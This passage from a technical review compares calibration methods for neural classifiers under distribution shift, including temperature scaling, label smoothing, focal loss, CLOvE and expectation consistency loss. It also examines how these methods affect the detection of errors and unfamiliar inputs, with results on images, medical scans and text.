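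So the textures only raise the temperature above what clean data would justify, and the network learns nothing about the new hospital from them. This would explain why the kind of unrelated image hardly mattered. The benefit appeared both on natural photographs, which resemble the textures somewhat, and on medical scans, which don't.

It would also explain the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues saw on five of the eight tasks, where the methods with the lowest error on shifted data had a higher error on clean data. They found that the number of textures should depend on the number of held-out clean images. With about 10% as many textures as clean images, most corrections reached a point on most tasks where neither the clean nor the shifted error could fall without the other rising.

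Some of the methods Roschewitz and colleagues tested can do more than apply one temperature. Energy-based scaling sets a temperature for each image by comparing the image's energy (minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) with the typical energies of correct predictions and of mistakes. In principle, it could lower confidence only on unfamiliar images. Its designers included the unrelated images from the start. When every correction had access to the textures, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference between energy-based scaling and the others, and plain temperature scaling was the most consistent across tasks.

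Another method, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature based on how far an image's features in the network are from those of the training images. It helped substantially on mammograms, had little effect on many other tasks, and made some corrections worse on the tissue slides.

The combined penalties remain a reasonable choice for someone who can't apply any correction. On shifted data, the calibration of their uncorrected probabilities did not differ significantly from that of any network corrected with textures.

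### Pretrained networks and ensembles

Networks that started from pretrained encoders were better calibrated on shifted data than those trained from scratch, whichever correction was used afterward. Their Brier scores improved most, partly because they were also more accurate. Size doesn't explain the better calibration, because networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated the larger they were. When Roschewitz and colleagues compared vision transformers of the same size, the one that started from pretrained weights was better calibrated.

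The losses ranked in much the same order as before. Without correction, the combined penalties gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but they worsened calibration on clean data on three of those six. Temperature scaling with textures had the lowest average of clean and shifted ECE on six tasks.

Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging the probabilities of three randomly chosen networks. With every correction, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. Averaging lowers confidence whenever the members disagree. If two networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. Networks probably disagree more on unfamiliar images, so an ensemble can lower its confidence where accuracy falls, which a single temperature can't do.

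That leaves less overconfidence to remove, and several results fit this reading:

- Adding textures to the temperature fit often made ensembles worse. Error on shifted data rose for eye disease, mammograms and tissue slides, and error on clean data rose even more.
- Scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the average. Scaling the average gave lower ECE on clean data in five tasks.
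- Without any correction, ensembles of networks trained with both penalties were better calibrated under shift than ensembles trained with cross-entropy on all eight tasks. On clean data they had a higher ECE on five.

Roschewitz and colleagues got the best overall results without a calibration loss, by scaling pretrained networks one at a time with ordinary clean data and then averaging them.

### Calibration in every training domain

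All the losses so far treat the training data as one pool. If the data come from several hospitals, one can require calibration at each one separately. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that this also helps a network on hospitals outside the training data.

Wald and colleagues start from a disagreement between domains. Suppose that patients to whom a network gives a 0.9 probability of illness are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another. Whatever led the network to 0.9 is then probably not a stable sign of illness. Wald and colleagues call an unstable sign like this a spurious correlation. Their example is a mark that technicians put on X-rays, which may go with illness in one hospital but not in the next.

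They call a classifier "invariant" if each output value corresponds to the same true probability in every training domain, and they prove that this is nearly equivalent to being calibrated in every domain. For example, if an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 85% in two hospitals, changing 0.9 to 0.85 corrects it in both. No single correction works if the true probability is 85% in one hospital and 95% in the other.

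A small calculation shows how a spurious feature breaks calibration. Suppose half the patients are ill and a classifier adds two measurements. The first reflects the illness and averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. The second reflects the technician's marks, and its average differs between hospitals. Each measurement has variance 1 around its average. The table shows the true chance of illness when the sum is 1.

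| Hospital | Average of the marks in ill / healthy patients | True chance of illness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training hospital A | +1 / −1 | 88% |
| Training hospital B | +0.5 / −0.5 | 82% |
| New hospital | −1 / +1 | 50% |

No single output for a sum of 1 is right in both training hospitals, so a classifier that relies on the marks can't be calibrated in both. A classifier that ignores the marks can be calibrated in both, and it stays calibrated in the new hospital.

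Wald and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers and normally distributed features. If a classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many training domains as there are spurious features, it must give those features zero weight, apart from special cases with probability zero. The classifier is then also calibrated in every new domain of this kind. They prove a similar result for linear regression.

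The condition on the number of domains is hard to meet. Their tissue-slide experiment used four training hospitals, which would be enough to cover at most one spurious feature, and an image network can learn many. They call the theory a motivation for the method, not a full justification.

### The penalty and the WILDS results

The penalty, CLOvE (calibration loss over environments), is squared maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) computed within each training domain and added up:

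$$L = \sum_{e}\bigl(L_{CE}^{\,e} + \lambda\,\text{MMCE}_e^2\bigr)$$

Here *e* runs over the domains and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wald and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, exp(−2.5(*r* − *r*′)²), where *r* and *r*′ are the confidences of two predictions. It gives predictions with confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 a weight of 0.975, so the penalty probably does little more than compare average confidence with accuracy in each domain.

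The first test of the idea used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour went with certain digits in training, and the link was reversed in the test data. Across 300 networks trained with different methods and settings, average ECE in the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on the test data. The networks that were calibrated in each training domain were therefore the ones that had learned to use shape instead of colour. A rival measure of invariance had a correlation of only −0.59 with test accuracy.

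The next experiments used WILDS, a benchmark of datasets with real shifts. The table shows results on three tasks for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over four runs. Isotonic regression corrects a network's confidence after training by fitting a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. The "worst-domain" version uses the curve whose largest error on any single domain is smallest.

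| Task and measure | No correction | Isotonic regression | Worst-domain version | CLOvE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumour in tissue slides, accuracy at a new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic online comments, accuracy averaged over groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

These figures are accuracies, and Wald and colleagues don't give the calibration error on the unseen domains in these comparisons. The results therefore support their claim about accuracy, but they are little evidence of whether a classifier stays calibrated in a new hospital. Their proof for linear classifiers is the main reason to expect that it does.

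The accuracy gain on the satellite images is large compared with the spread between runs, which was under 2 points. The 9-point gain on the tissue slides is less certain because the uncorrected networks varied by 14 points between runs. For the online comments, most of the gain came from plain isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve, which never reverses the order of two comments, so in a two-class task it can change accuracy only by moving comments across the 0.5 threshold. The uncorrected networks seem to have had a badly placed threshold.

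CLOvE also has an advantage unrelated to domains. Wald and colleagues froze most of the network and used the validation images to train a new small network on its internal activations. The original network had not been trained on these images, so it still made mistakes on them that the penalty could act on, unlike a large network that has fitted its whole training set. But their comparison does not include the same small network trained without the penalty, so some of the gain may come from retraining the last layers on new data.

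### Text classifiers

Label smoothing has its best reported results under shift on text. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with about 110 million parameters each, on three tasks:

- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither
- deciding whether two sentences mean the same
- choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence

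Each task has one test set from the same source as the training data and another from a different source. For example, networks trained to match questions from Quora were also tested on matching posts from Twitter. For sentence continuation, the test set from a different source is HellaSwag, which contains adversarial examples that exploit the biases of pretrained models.

The table gives ECE with ten bins, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the figure for BERT, then RoBERTa. The accuracies are for the networks trained with cross-entropy. Desai and Durrett fitted the temperatures on data from the training source.

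| Test data | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, same source | 90% / 91% | 2.5% / 1.9% | 1.1% / 0.8% | 7.1% / 6.4% |
| Sentence pairs, new source | 74% / 79% | 7.0% / 3.6% | 3.6% / 1.5% | 3.7% / 4.5% |
| Same meaning, Quora | 90% / 91% | 2.7% / 2.3% | 1.0% / 0.9% | 6.3% / 6.1% |
| Same meaning, Twitter | 88% / 87% | 8.5% / 9.6% | 7.2% / 7.9% | 6.3% / 8.9% |
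| Continuations, same source | 79% / 82% | 2.5% / 1.8% | 0.9% / 0.8% | 10.0% / 8.8% |
| Continuations, HellaSwag | 34% / 42% | 12.6% / 11.9% | 12.8% / 11.2% | 5.7% / 2.1% |

On data from the training source, label smoothing gave worse calibration than cross-entropy in all six comparisons. Desai and Durrett moved 0.1 of the target probability to the wrong classes, and with that target an ideal network at these accuracies would be 7 to 9 points underconfident. The measured calibration errors were 6 to 10%, so most of the error on this data was probably underconfidence caused by smoothing.

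On data from a new source, label smoothing gave better calibration than uncorrected cross-entropy in five of the six comparisons. Compared with temperature-scaled cross-entropy, it was better in three and worse in three. Two of the three better results were on HellaSwag, where accuracy had collapsed. On the new sentence pairs, where RoBERTa's accuracy had fallen by only about 12 points, label smoothing was clearly worse than temperature scaling.

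The HellaSwag results are the best evidence so far that label smoothing does more than its target requires. If RoBERTa trained with cross-entropy was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on HellaSwag was about 54%. The smoothed target would lower that by only about 4 points, yet ECE fell by almost 10 points. Either the smoothed network was much less confident than the target implies, or its accuracy was different. The published tables don't include its accuracy.

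Temperature scaling failed on HellaSwag because BERT was already well calibrated on continuations from the training source, so its fitted temperature was 0.99, which barely changes its predictions. A temperature fitted on HellaSwag itself would have been 3.61. The best temperature for Twitter was 2.91, compared with 1.34 for Quora. Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may be closely related to the size of the shift. But a user with no labels from the new source can't compute that temperature.

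In their experiments, temperature scaling raised the smoothed networks' ECE on data from the training source, from 7.1% to 8.4% in one case. A temperature below 1 should correct underconfidence, so the fit for these networks may have gone wrong. Their figures for label smoothing with temperature scaling are therefore weak evidence about either method.

Pretraining mattered at least as much as the loss, as it did on images. On HellaSwag, two older text networks without pretraining had ECEs of 40% and 20%, compared with about 12% for the pretrained BERT and RoBERTa. But pretraining brought no such gain on Twitter.

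*Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites findings that smaller pretrained models give more reliable probabilities and that a classifier can be overconfident on text from a new domain merely because the text contains keywords from the training data. These keywords mislead the classifier as the technician's marks did in the X-ray example, and lowering all confidences uniformly does not correct this.

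### Using unlabelled data from the new domain

A hospital that installs a new scanner has images from it on the first day, but no labels for them yet. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses such unlabelled images during training. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the true class probabilities for any given input stay the same.

They begin by asking when a shift of this kind leaves calibration unchanged. Take all the inputs to which a network gives a certain confidence, such as 0.9. The network's accuracy on them is the average of their true probabilities. A shift can replace these inputs with others that also get 0.9. Calibration stays the same if, and only if, the average true probability at each level of confidence is the same in the old domain and the new one. Writing *S* for the network's output and *s* and *t* for the old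 and new domains, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_s(X|S)}\bigl[P(Y|X)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_t(X|S)}\bigl[P(Y|X)\bigr]$$

This condition is weaker than requiring the inputs to look alike. In the paper's example, the input is a single number *x*, centred on −0.5 in the old domain and on 0.5 in the new one. The network gives class 1 a probability of 1 − 0.25*x*², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|*x*|. Both depend only on the size of *x*, so the shift doesn't change the true probability at a given output. At an output of 0.75, the true probability is 0.5 in both domains. The condition preserves the network's existing calibration, including this 25-point error, so the network must first be calibrated on the old domain.

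The loss turns the condition into a penalty. Its steps are:

1. Add a second output layer to the network, train it on the labelled data with the rest of the network frozen, and use its output as an estimate of the true class probabilities.
2. Sort the labelled images from the old domain and the unlabelled images from the new one into the same soft bins by confidence, much as in soft-binned ECE.
3. In each bin, average the second layer's estimates separately for the two domains.
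4. Add up the differences between the averages, weighting each bin by its share of the new images, and add the total to cross-entropy.

Small batches would bias this total upwards, for the same reason that small bins bias ECE. Dong and colleagues avoid this by keeping running estimates of each bin's averages and pulling individual outputs towards them.

The first step is the weak point because the second layer learns only from labels in the old domain. Its estimates on the new images may be wrong in the same way as the network's own. If both are wrongly confident that an unfamiliar digit is a 7, the averages agree and the loss does not penalize the error. The theorem holds for the true probabilities, which are unknown.

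Dong and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST and USPS and photographed house numbers from SVHN. They trained on two of these datasets and tested on the third, over ten runs. The table gives the ECE of a 40-layer network on the test set. Robust learning and PseudoCal are rival methods that also use unlabelled data from the new domain. PseudoCal calibrates on a synthetic set made by mixing pairs of new images. The last column shows the ECE after calibration with labels from the new domain.

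| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 23.4% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Soft-binned ECE penalty | 23.6% | 15.9% | 81.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 21.6% | 13.1% | 77.2% |
| Robust learning | 14.8% | 7.9% | 42.0% |
| PseudoCal | 9.7% | 5.3% | 64.7% |
| Expectation consistency loss | 9.2% | 5.0% | 38.4% |
| With labels from the new domain | 1.4% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

The soft-binned ECE penalty, which measures calibration only on the training domains, made no difference on any of the three. Temperature scaling helped a little. Methods that used the unlabelled images did much better. Expectation consistency loss had a lower ECE than PseudoCal in eight of the nine pairings of test set and network, though often by less than the spread between runs. Accuracy rose or fell by at most about 2 points. Dong and colleagues did not include label smoothing or focal loss, so the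 comparison can't show how much simply lowering confidence would have helped.

Lowering the network's confidence would have removed most of the calibration error on SVHN. The cross-entropy network had an ECE of 80.8%, which means that it classified at most 19% of the house numbers correctly. If it had made the same predictions with a confidence of 0.1 each, its ECE would have been below 10%. Expectation consistency loss still left an ECE of 38%, nearly half that of cross-entropy.

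The method also relies on the assumption that inputs relate to labels in the same way in the new domain. This assumption fails when an illness is more common in the new hospital, because a patient with the same X-ray then has a different chance of having it.

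## Do these losses make errors and unfamiliar inputs harder to detect?

A hospital with a new scanner could let a network decide the clear cases and send the scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. This works if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, even if a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. Label smoothing and focal loss mostly change the average level of confidence, which doesn't matter for this use.

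### Calibration and ranking

A perfectly calibrated network can make mistakes with high confidence, since one in ten of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence is wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues are mistaken when they write that such a network should have low confidence whenever it misclassifies an input. Calibration only requires the right proportion of correct answers at each confidence level. It doesn't ensure that correct and incorrect answers have different confidence levels, which is necessary for detecting errors.

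The numbers in this table are invented. Two ten-class networks each make 100 predictions and get 80 right.

| Training loss | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 70 | 5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 10 | 15 |
| Calibration loss | 0.90 | 45 | 5 |
| Calibration loss | 0.70 | 35 | 15 |

The calibration loss lowers ECE from 17% to 0, but it also lowers the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, from 81% to 66%, counting ties as half. If a hospital accepts only the more confident answers, it gets 75 answers from the cross-entropy network and 50 from the calibrated one, with 5 errors in each set.

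Correcting the cross-entropy network's confidences after training would have been better for the hospital. Replacing 0.99 with 0.93 and 0.90 with 0.40 also gives an ECE of 0, and the AUROC stays at 81%.

Temperature scaling nearly preserves the order of inputs by confidence, but can change it when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has a single competing class with a logit 1 below the top, and another has nine competing classes, all 3.5 below. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.39, so the order reverses.

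### Label smoothing and unknown classes

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a wide 40-layer network on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with increasing amounts of label smoothing. They then tested how well it separated familiar test images from images of classes it had not been trained on, such as handwritten digits, clothing and scenes.

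Every amount of smoothing lowered the AUROC, and more smoothing lowered it further. ECE fell to a minimum, then rose as the network became underconfident. Up to that minimum, calibration improved while detection got worse, as in the invented example. Past the minimum, the AUROC dropped sharply for the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Lee and Cheon plot these results as curves, without giving values or the spread between runs.

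They explain the result by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that improves detection by fine-tuning a network on unrelated images. Its loss is

$$H(q,\,p_{\text{familiar}}) + \lambda\,H(u,\,p_{\text{unrelated}})$$

where *q* is the usual label and *u* gives every class the same probability. The second term teaches the network to be uncertain about images that belong to no class. Label smoothing contains the same term but applies it to the familiar images, so it trains the network to treat them partly as if they were unknown. Lee and Cheon also describe smoothing as distillation from a teacher that gives every image a uniform prediction.

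Both descriptions explain why confidence falls on familiar images. A lower AUROC also requires that confidence falls less on unknown-class inputs, probably because of the limit on the logit gap. With cross-entropy, a familiar image might have a gap of 12 between its top logit and the others, and a house number a gap of 6. In a ten-class network, these gaps give confidences of 0.9999 and 0.98, which are far enough apart to separate the two images. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the familiar image's gap to about 4.5. Training doesn't act on the house number directly, so its gap may also end up close to 4.5.

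Bahavan and colleagues' 2026 comparison, in which both ordinary and margin-based smoothing did worse than cross-entropy at this task, points the same way.

### Focal loss on two networks

Mukhoti and colleagues tested six losses on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and a wide 26-layer network. They scored each input by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, treating a more spread-out prediction as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The table gives AUROC before temperature scaling for separating CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN house numbers and from CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at the highest severity.

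| Loss | House numbers, 110 layers | House numbers, wide network | Noisy images, 110 layers | Noisy images, wide network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 61.7% | 96.8% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Brier loss | 94.8% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| MMCE | 85.3% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Label smoothing (ε = 0.05) | 68.7% | 84.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
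| FLSD-53 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

Temperature scaling changed these figures by at most 2.4 points, and it made cross-entropy slightly worse in three of the four columns.

On house numbers, label smoothing did 12 points worse than cross-entropy with the wide network but 7 points better with the 110-layer network. Focal loss did better than cross-entropy with both, by 1.4 points with the wide network and 35 points with the 110-layer network. The architecture, or chance, appears to matter more here than the loss.

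Chance probably accounts for much of the difference in these results. FLSD-53 and focal loss with γ = 3 are almost the same loss, but their AUROCs on the 110-layer network differ by 6 points. The test sets contain thousands of images, so sampling can't explain a gap that size. The gap gives a rough idea of how much the result changes from one training run to the next, which Mukhoti and colleagues don't report for this experiment. The 1.4-point gain on the wide network is well within that range. The 35-point gain is outside it, but the cross-entropy network used for comparison barely did better than guessing and could easily be the result of an unlucky run. Results on two architectures are enough to refute the claim that calibration losses always harm the detection of unknown classes, but not to establish that focal loss improves it.

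The 110-layer results also show that a lower ECE does not always come with a higher AUROC. Label smoothing had a lower ECE than the Brier loss on clean CIFAR-10 images (2.09% against 2.56%), but its AUROC on house numbers was 26 points lower. MMCE had a higher ECE than cross-entropy (5.08% against 4.41%), but its AUROC was 24 points higher.

### Separating noisy images from clean ones

The noise columns are more consistent. Label smoothing was 5 to 10 points worse than cross-entropy with both networks, and FLSD-53 was 6 to 8 points better. The AUROC here does not measure calibration, so these results are not evidence that focal loss stays calibrated on corrupted images.

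A noisy photograph of a cat still has a right answer, unlike a house number. If a network classifies 95% of both clean and noisy images correctly and always gives a confidence of 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated on both. Its AUROC for telling them apart is 50%, because its confidence is the same on every image. The invented cross-entropy network from earlier has an average confidence of 98% on clean images and 85% on corrupted ones. If every image in each group had exactly that confidence, the AUROC would be 100%, although the network would be 25 points overconfident on the corrupted images.

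A high AUROC on noisy images means that confidence falls when noise is added, but not that it falls far enough or that it falls on the images the network gets wrong. A hospital could use the drop in confidence to notice a faulty scanner, but to catch wrong diagnoses it needs confidence to fall on those misclassified images.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) measured how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones on clean images. They trained four kinds of network on the CIFAR sets, three times each. The table gives the average AUROC, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second. DenseNet and ConvMixer are two other image network designs, and the L1 penalty is the logit penalty that Wang and colleagues also used.

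| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | L1 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 layers | 90.8% / 85.0% | 81.9% / 82.9% | 90.7% / 84.2% | 87.2% / 82.7% |
| Wide network | 93.2% / 87.8% | 85.3% / 86.8% | 91.9% / 86.9% | 91.1% / 86.2% |
| DenseNet | 92.9% / 86.5% | 84.5% / 85.3% | 92.3% / 85.6% | 91.4% / 85.5% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% / 86.3% | 86.0% / 84.7% | 91.3% / 85.2% | 88.4% / 85.0% |

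No loss scored higher than cross-entropy in any of the eight pairings. Label smoothing scored 6 to 9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 2 points lower on CIFAR-100. Focal loss scored lower by about a point or less in most pairings, and some of its gaps on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the spread between runs. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network scored 85.9% with cross-entropy, 85.1% with label smoothing and 84.8% with focal loss.

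The damage from focal loss is small and not quite consistent. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a longer version of the study with a slightly different training schedule. In it, focal loss was half a point better than cross-entropy for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and worse in the other five pairings of network and dataset. Label smoothing again did worse on CIFAR-10, by 9 to 10 points.

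Focal loss improved calibration, cutting the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 4.14% to 1.60%, while AUROC stayed nearly the same. For DenseNet, ECE fell from 2.96% to 1.36% and AUROC fell by 0.6 points.

Temperature scaling doesn't help detect errors either. With the temperature fitted on held-out data, the AUROC for error detection fell by 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Even the best temperature Zhu and colleagues found using the test data raised it by no more than 0.3 points. But these drops are much smaller than those from label smoothing, and temperature scaling doesn't change the network, so a user can rank predictions by the original confidence and use the scaled one as a probability.

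The 2022 study also measured the share of errors that pass when the confidence threshold is set to keep 95% of a network's correct answers. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the share was 45.0% with cross-entropy and 44.8% with label smoothing, and the other networks show no clear pattern. Smoothing therefore did little harm at this lenient threshold. However, the average error rate over all possible thresholds rose from about 1.0% to 2.5%, so the harm must come at strict thresholds, where smoothing puts mistakes among the most confident answers.

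Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation like that of Wang and colleagues, who argued that regularisation destroys information about which inputs are hard. They say that lowering confidence on every image makes right answers underconfident, so their confidence overlaps more with that of wrong answers. One of their plots shows that label smoothing lowers the overall ECE but raises the ECE of right predictions. This is weak evidence, because accuracy among right predictions is always 100%, so their ECE is 1 minus their average confidence. Any loss that lowers their confidence will therefore raise their ECE, even if confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as before. The histograms of confidence are better evidence, because they show right and wrong answers overlapping more after label smoothing.

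### How smoothing disturbs the ranking

In theory, label smoothing should not change how inputs rank by confidence, because an ideal smoothed network's confidence still rises with the true probability of its predicted class. The harm must therefore come from inputs on which the network is not ideal.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, used the gradients of the logits to explain why label smoothing makes it harder to reject the predictions that are most likely wrong.

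1. Smoothing adds ε(q_k − 1/*K*) to the cross-entropy gradient on logit *k*, where q_k is the original label. Averaged over inputs of the same kind, q_k becomes the true probability η_k of the class, so the added term is

$$\varepsilon\,\eta_k - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

2. The part −ε/*K* raises all logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities.
3. The other part, εη_k, pushes a logit down in proportion to the true probability of its class. For the predicted class that is the chance that the prediction is right.
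4. Smoothing therefore holds down the top logit most on the predictions that deserve the most confidence, and least on the likely mistakes.

If a ten-class network trained with label smoothing (ε = 0.1) gives two predictions a confidence of 0.95, one may be 99% likely to be right and the other only 50%. On average, smoothing adds 0.089 to the gradient of the top logit for the reliable prediction and 0.040 for the doubtful one, so it pushes the reliable prediction's logit down more strongly.

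With ordinary labels, where each training image has one labelled class, smoothing pushes down only the logit of that class, apart from an equal shift of all logits. This lowers the network's confidence when it predicts the labelled class, but raises its confidence when it mistakenly predicts another class, because the labelled class then competes less strongly with the predicted one.

This explanation gets the direction of the harm right, but it may not account for its size, because the added term is only part of the gradient. For the two inputs above, the full gradient on the top logit (output minus target) is −0.04 for the reliable prediction and +0.45 for the doubtful one with cross-entropy, and +0.05 and +0.49 with label smoothing. Both losses push the doubtful prediction down much harder than the reliable one. Label smoothing shrinks the difference between the two gradients by a fraction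 ε, from 0.49 to 0.44.

This explanation depends on the network making wrong predictions on its training data, and large networks trained on the CIFAR sets eventually make none. Xia and colleagues answer that they measured the effect on new images, so it carries over from training. Their results show that the harm is real, but not that this mechanism causes all of it. The explanation is more convincing on ImageNet, where networks usually go on misclassifying many training images.

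They did find slight evidence of the mechanism in a 50-layer ImageNet network. When the network was trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions had a higher maximum logit on average than correct predictions with the same confidence. With cross-entropy, there was little difference. The pattern was weaker in a vision transformer and in a network that labels every pixel of street scenes, but still visible at high confidence.

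Focal loss, by contrast, never pushes down the logit of the labelled class, and its gradient on images with a low true-class probability is somewhat larger than cross-entropy's. This may be why it does so much less damage to the ranking.

### Accepted errors on photographs and sketches

Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch with simple recipes, changing only the smoothing strength ε. They avoided augmentations that mix the labels of two images, which would have interfered with the comparison. On ImageNet, smoothing often lowered the overall error rate slightly. But when the networks could reject a good share of the images, the smoothed ones made more mistakes on the images they kept, and a larger ε made this worse. If a user requires an error rate of at most 1%, the smoothed networks can accept almost no images.

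In a street scene, the networks trained with cross-entropy and with label smoothing both misclassified part of a pavement as road. Only the label-smoothed network made this error with some of its highest confidence.

Xia and colleagues also tested the ranking under shift, which Zhu and colleagues' comparison of calibration losses did not. They combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes from ImageNet-Sketch. For each network, they accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, which is 9,088 images.

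| Loss | Sketches accepted, 50 layers | Errors accepted, 50 layers | Sketches accepted, vision transformer | Errors accepted, vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 1,148 | 168 (1.8%) | 559 | 125 (1.4%) |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1,666 | 470 (5.2%) | 859 | 260 (2.9%) |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 2,280 | 774 (8.5%) | 1,161 | 357 (3.9%) |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 2,362 | 905 (10.0%) | 1,470 | 548 (6.0%) |

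With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, a common setting, the 50-layer network accepted almost three times as many errors as it did with cross-entropy, and most of the additional ones came from the sketches. It accepted more sketches and was worse at rejecting those it had misclassified, so 17.8% of the sketches it accepted were wrong, compared with 6.4% for cross-entropy.

Label smoothing combined with an entropy penalty lowered the ECE on shifted data in most of Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks. If the sketches are typical, a network can have a lower ECE under shift but be a worse guide to which of its answers a person should check. None of these studies measured both ECE and error detection on the same shifted data, so how often this happens is unknown.

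Outside large image sets, smoothed networks also ranked errors less well on CIFAR-100, on film reviews (where they were more accurate) and, to a lesser extent, on two tables of customer data. For the last two tasks, Xia and colleagues used ε = 0.6, far above the usual values, and the tables contain few errors to rank.

Label smoothing has been suggested as an explanation for the earlier finding that many of the most accurate public ImageNet networks are poor at rejecting their own errors. Many of those networks were trained with smoothed labels, but their training recipes also differ in plenty of other ways, so this remains a plausible guess.

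### Normalising the logits after training

Because the largest logit of a smoothed network still carries information about errors, a different score can recover some of what the softmax confidence loses. Xia and colleagues used one from Cattelan and Silva, who had found that it helped many trained networks but not all. It subtracts the average logit z̄ and divides the largest result by the length of the whole logit vector:

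$$s = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k-\bar z)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\bar z|^{p}\right)^{1/p}}$$

The power *p* is a setting, which they chose between 1 and 8 on held-out images. The weights and the predictions stay the same.

Suppose a ten-class network gives one image top logits of 5 and 3 and another image 8 and 6, with all the other logits at 0. The softmax confidences are 0.84 and 0.88, so the second image ranks higher. With *p* = 5, the normalised scores are 0.992 and 0.969, so the first ranks higher. The normalised score is lower when the second-largest logit is large relative to the top one, and a network trained with label smoothing tends to make its mistakes on such images.

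Xia and colleagues prove that when all logits are positive, adding the same positive constant to each lowers the normalised score but not the softmax confidence. This alone can't explain why the method works, because subtracting the average cancels any such constant. Their appendix argues more usefully that only the few largest logits matter much to either score, and that these can rise together while the rest stay near zero, as in the example.

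The normalised score removed most of the harm on ImageNet and the street scenes, bringing the smoothed networks close to the cross-entropy ones. It did almost nothing for networks trained with cross-entropy, where the largest logit adds little information. A user can therefore have the small accuracy gain of smoothing without losing the ability to reject errors, but needs a held-out set to choose *p*. Because the score isn't a probability, someone who wants both calibrated confidence and a good ranking would have to use two numbers for each prediction or fit another correction to the normalised score.

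Setting ε below zero would reverse the push on the top logit, but Xia and colleagues found that this can make training unstable, and Wang and colleagues also tried it without success.

### Errors and unknown classes need different scores

LogitNorm (Wei et al., 2022) is a different method with a similar name. It normalises the logits during training to curb overconfidence on unknown-class inputs. Zhu et al. (2024) confirmed that such detection methods find unknown classes, then tested them on ordinary errors. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second. The energy score is computed from the logits of the cross-entropy network.

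| Method | 110 layers | Wide network | DenseNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 90.1% / 84.9% | 93.1% / 88.5% | 93.1% / 86.2% |
| LogitNorm | 88.8% / 79.6% | 91.1% / 82.2% | 88.7% / 78.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.0% / 83.8% | 93.1% / 86.4% | 91.4% / 84.3% |
| Energy score | 84.7% / 76.8% | 90.5% / 85.1% | 89.2% / 78.0% |

Wei and colleagues' LogitNorm was worse than plain cross-entropy at detecting errors in every case, by up to 8 points, and the 110-layer network also lost 1.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Xia and colleagues' normalisation, by contrast, helps networks trained with label smoothing to detect errors.

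The reason is that the two tasks need different rules. Zhu and colleagues show that the best rule for catching errors is to reject an input when its most likely class has a low probability. For catching unknown classes, the best rule is to reject an input when similar inputs are much rarer among the known classes than outside them.

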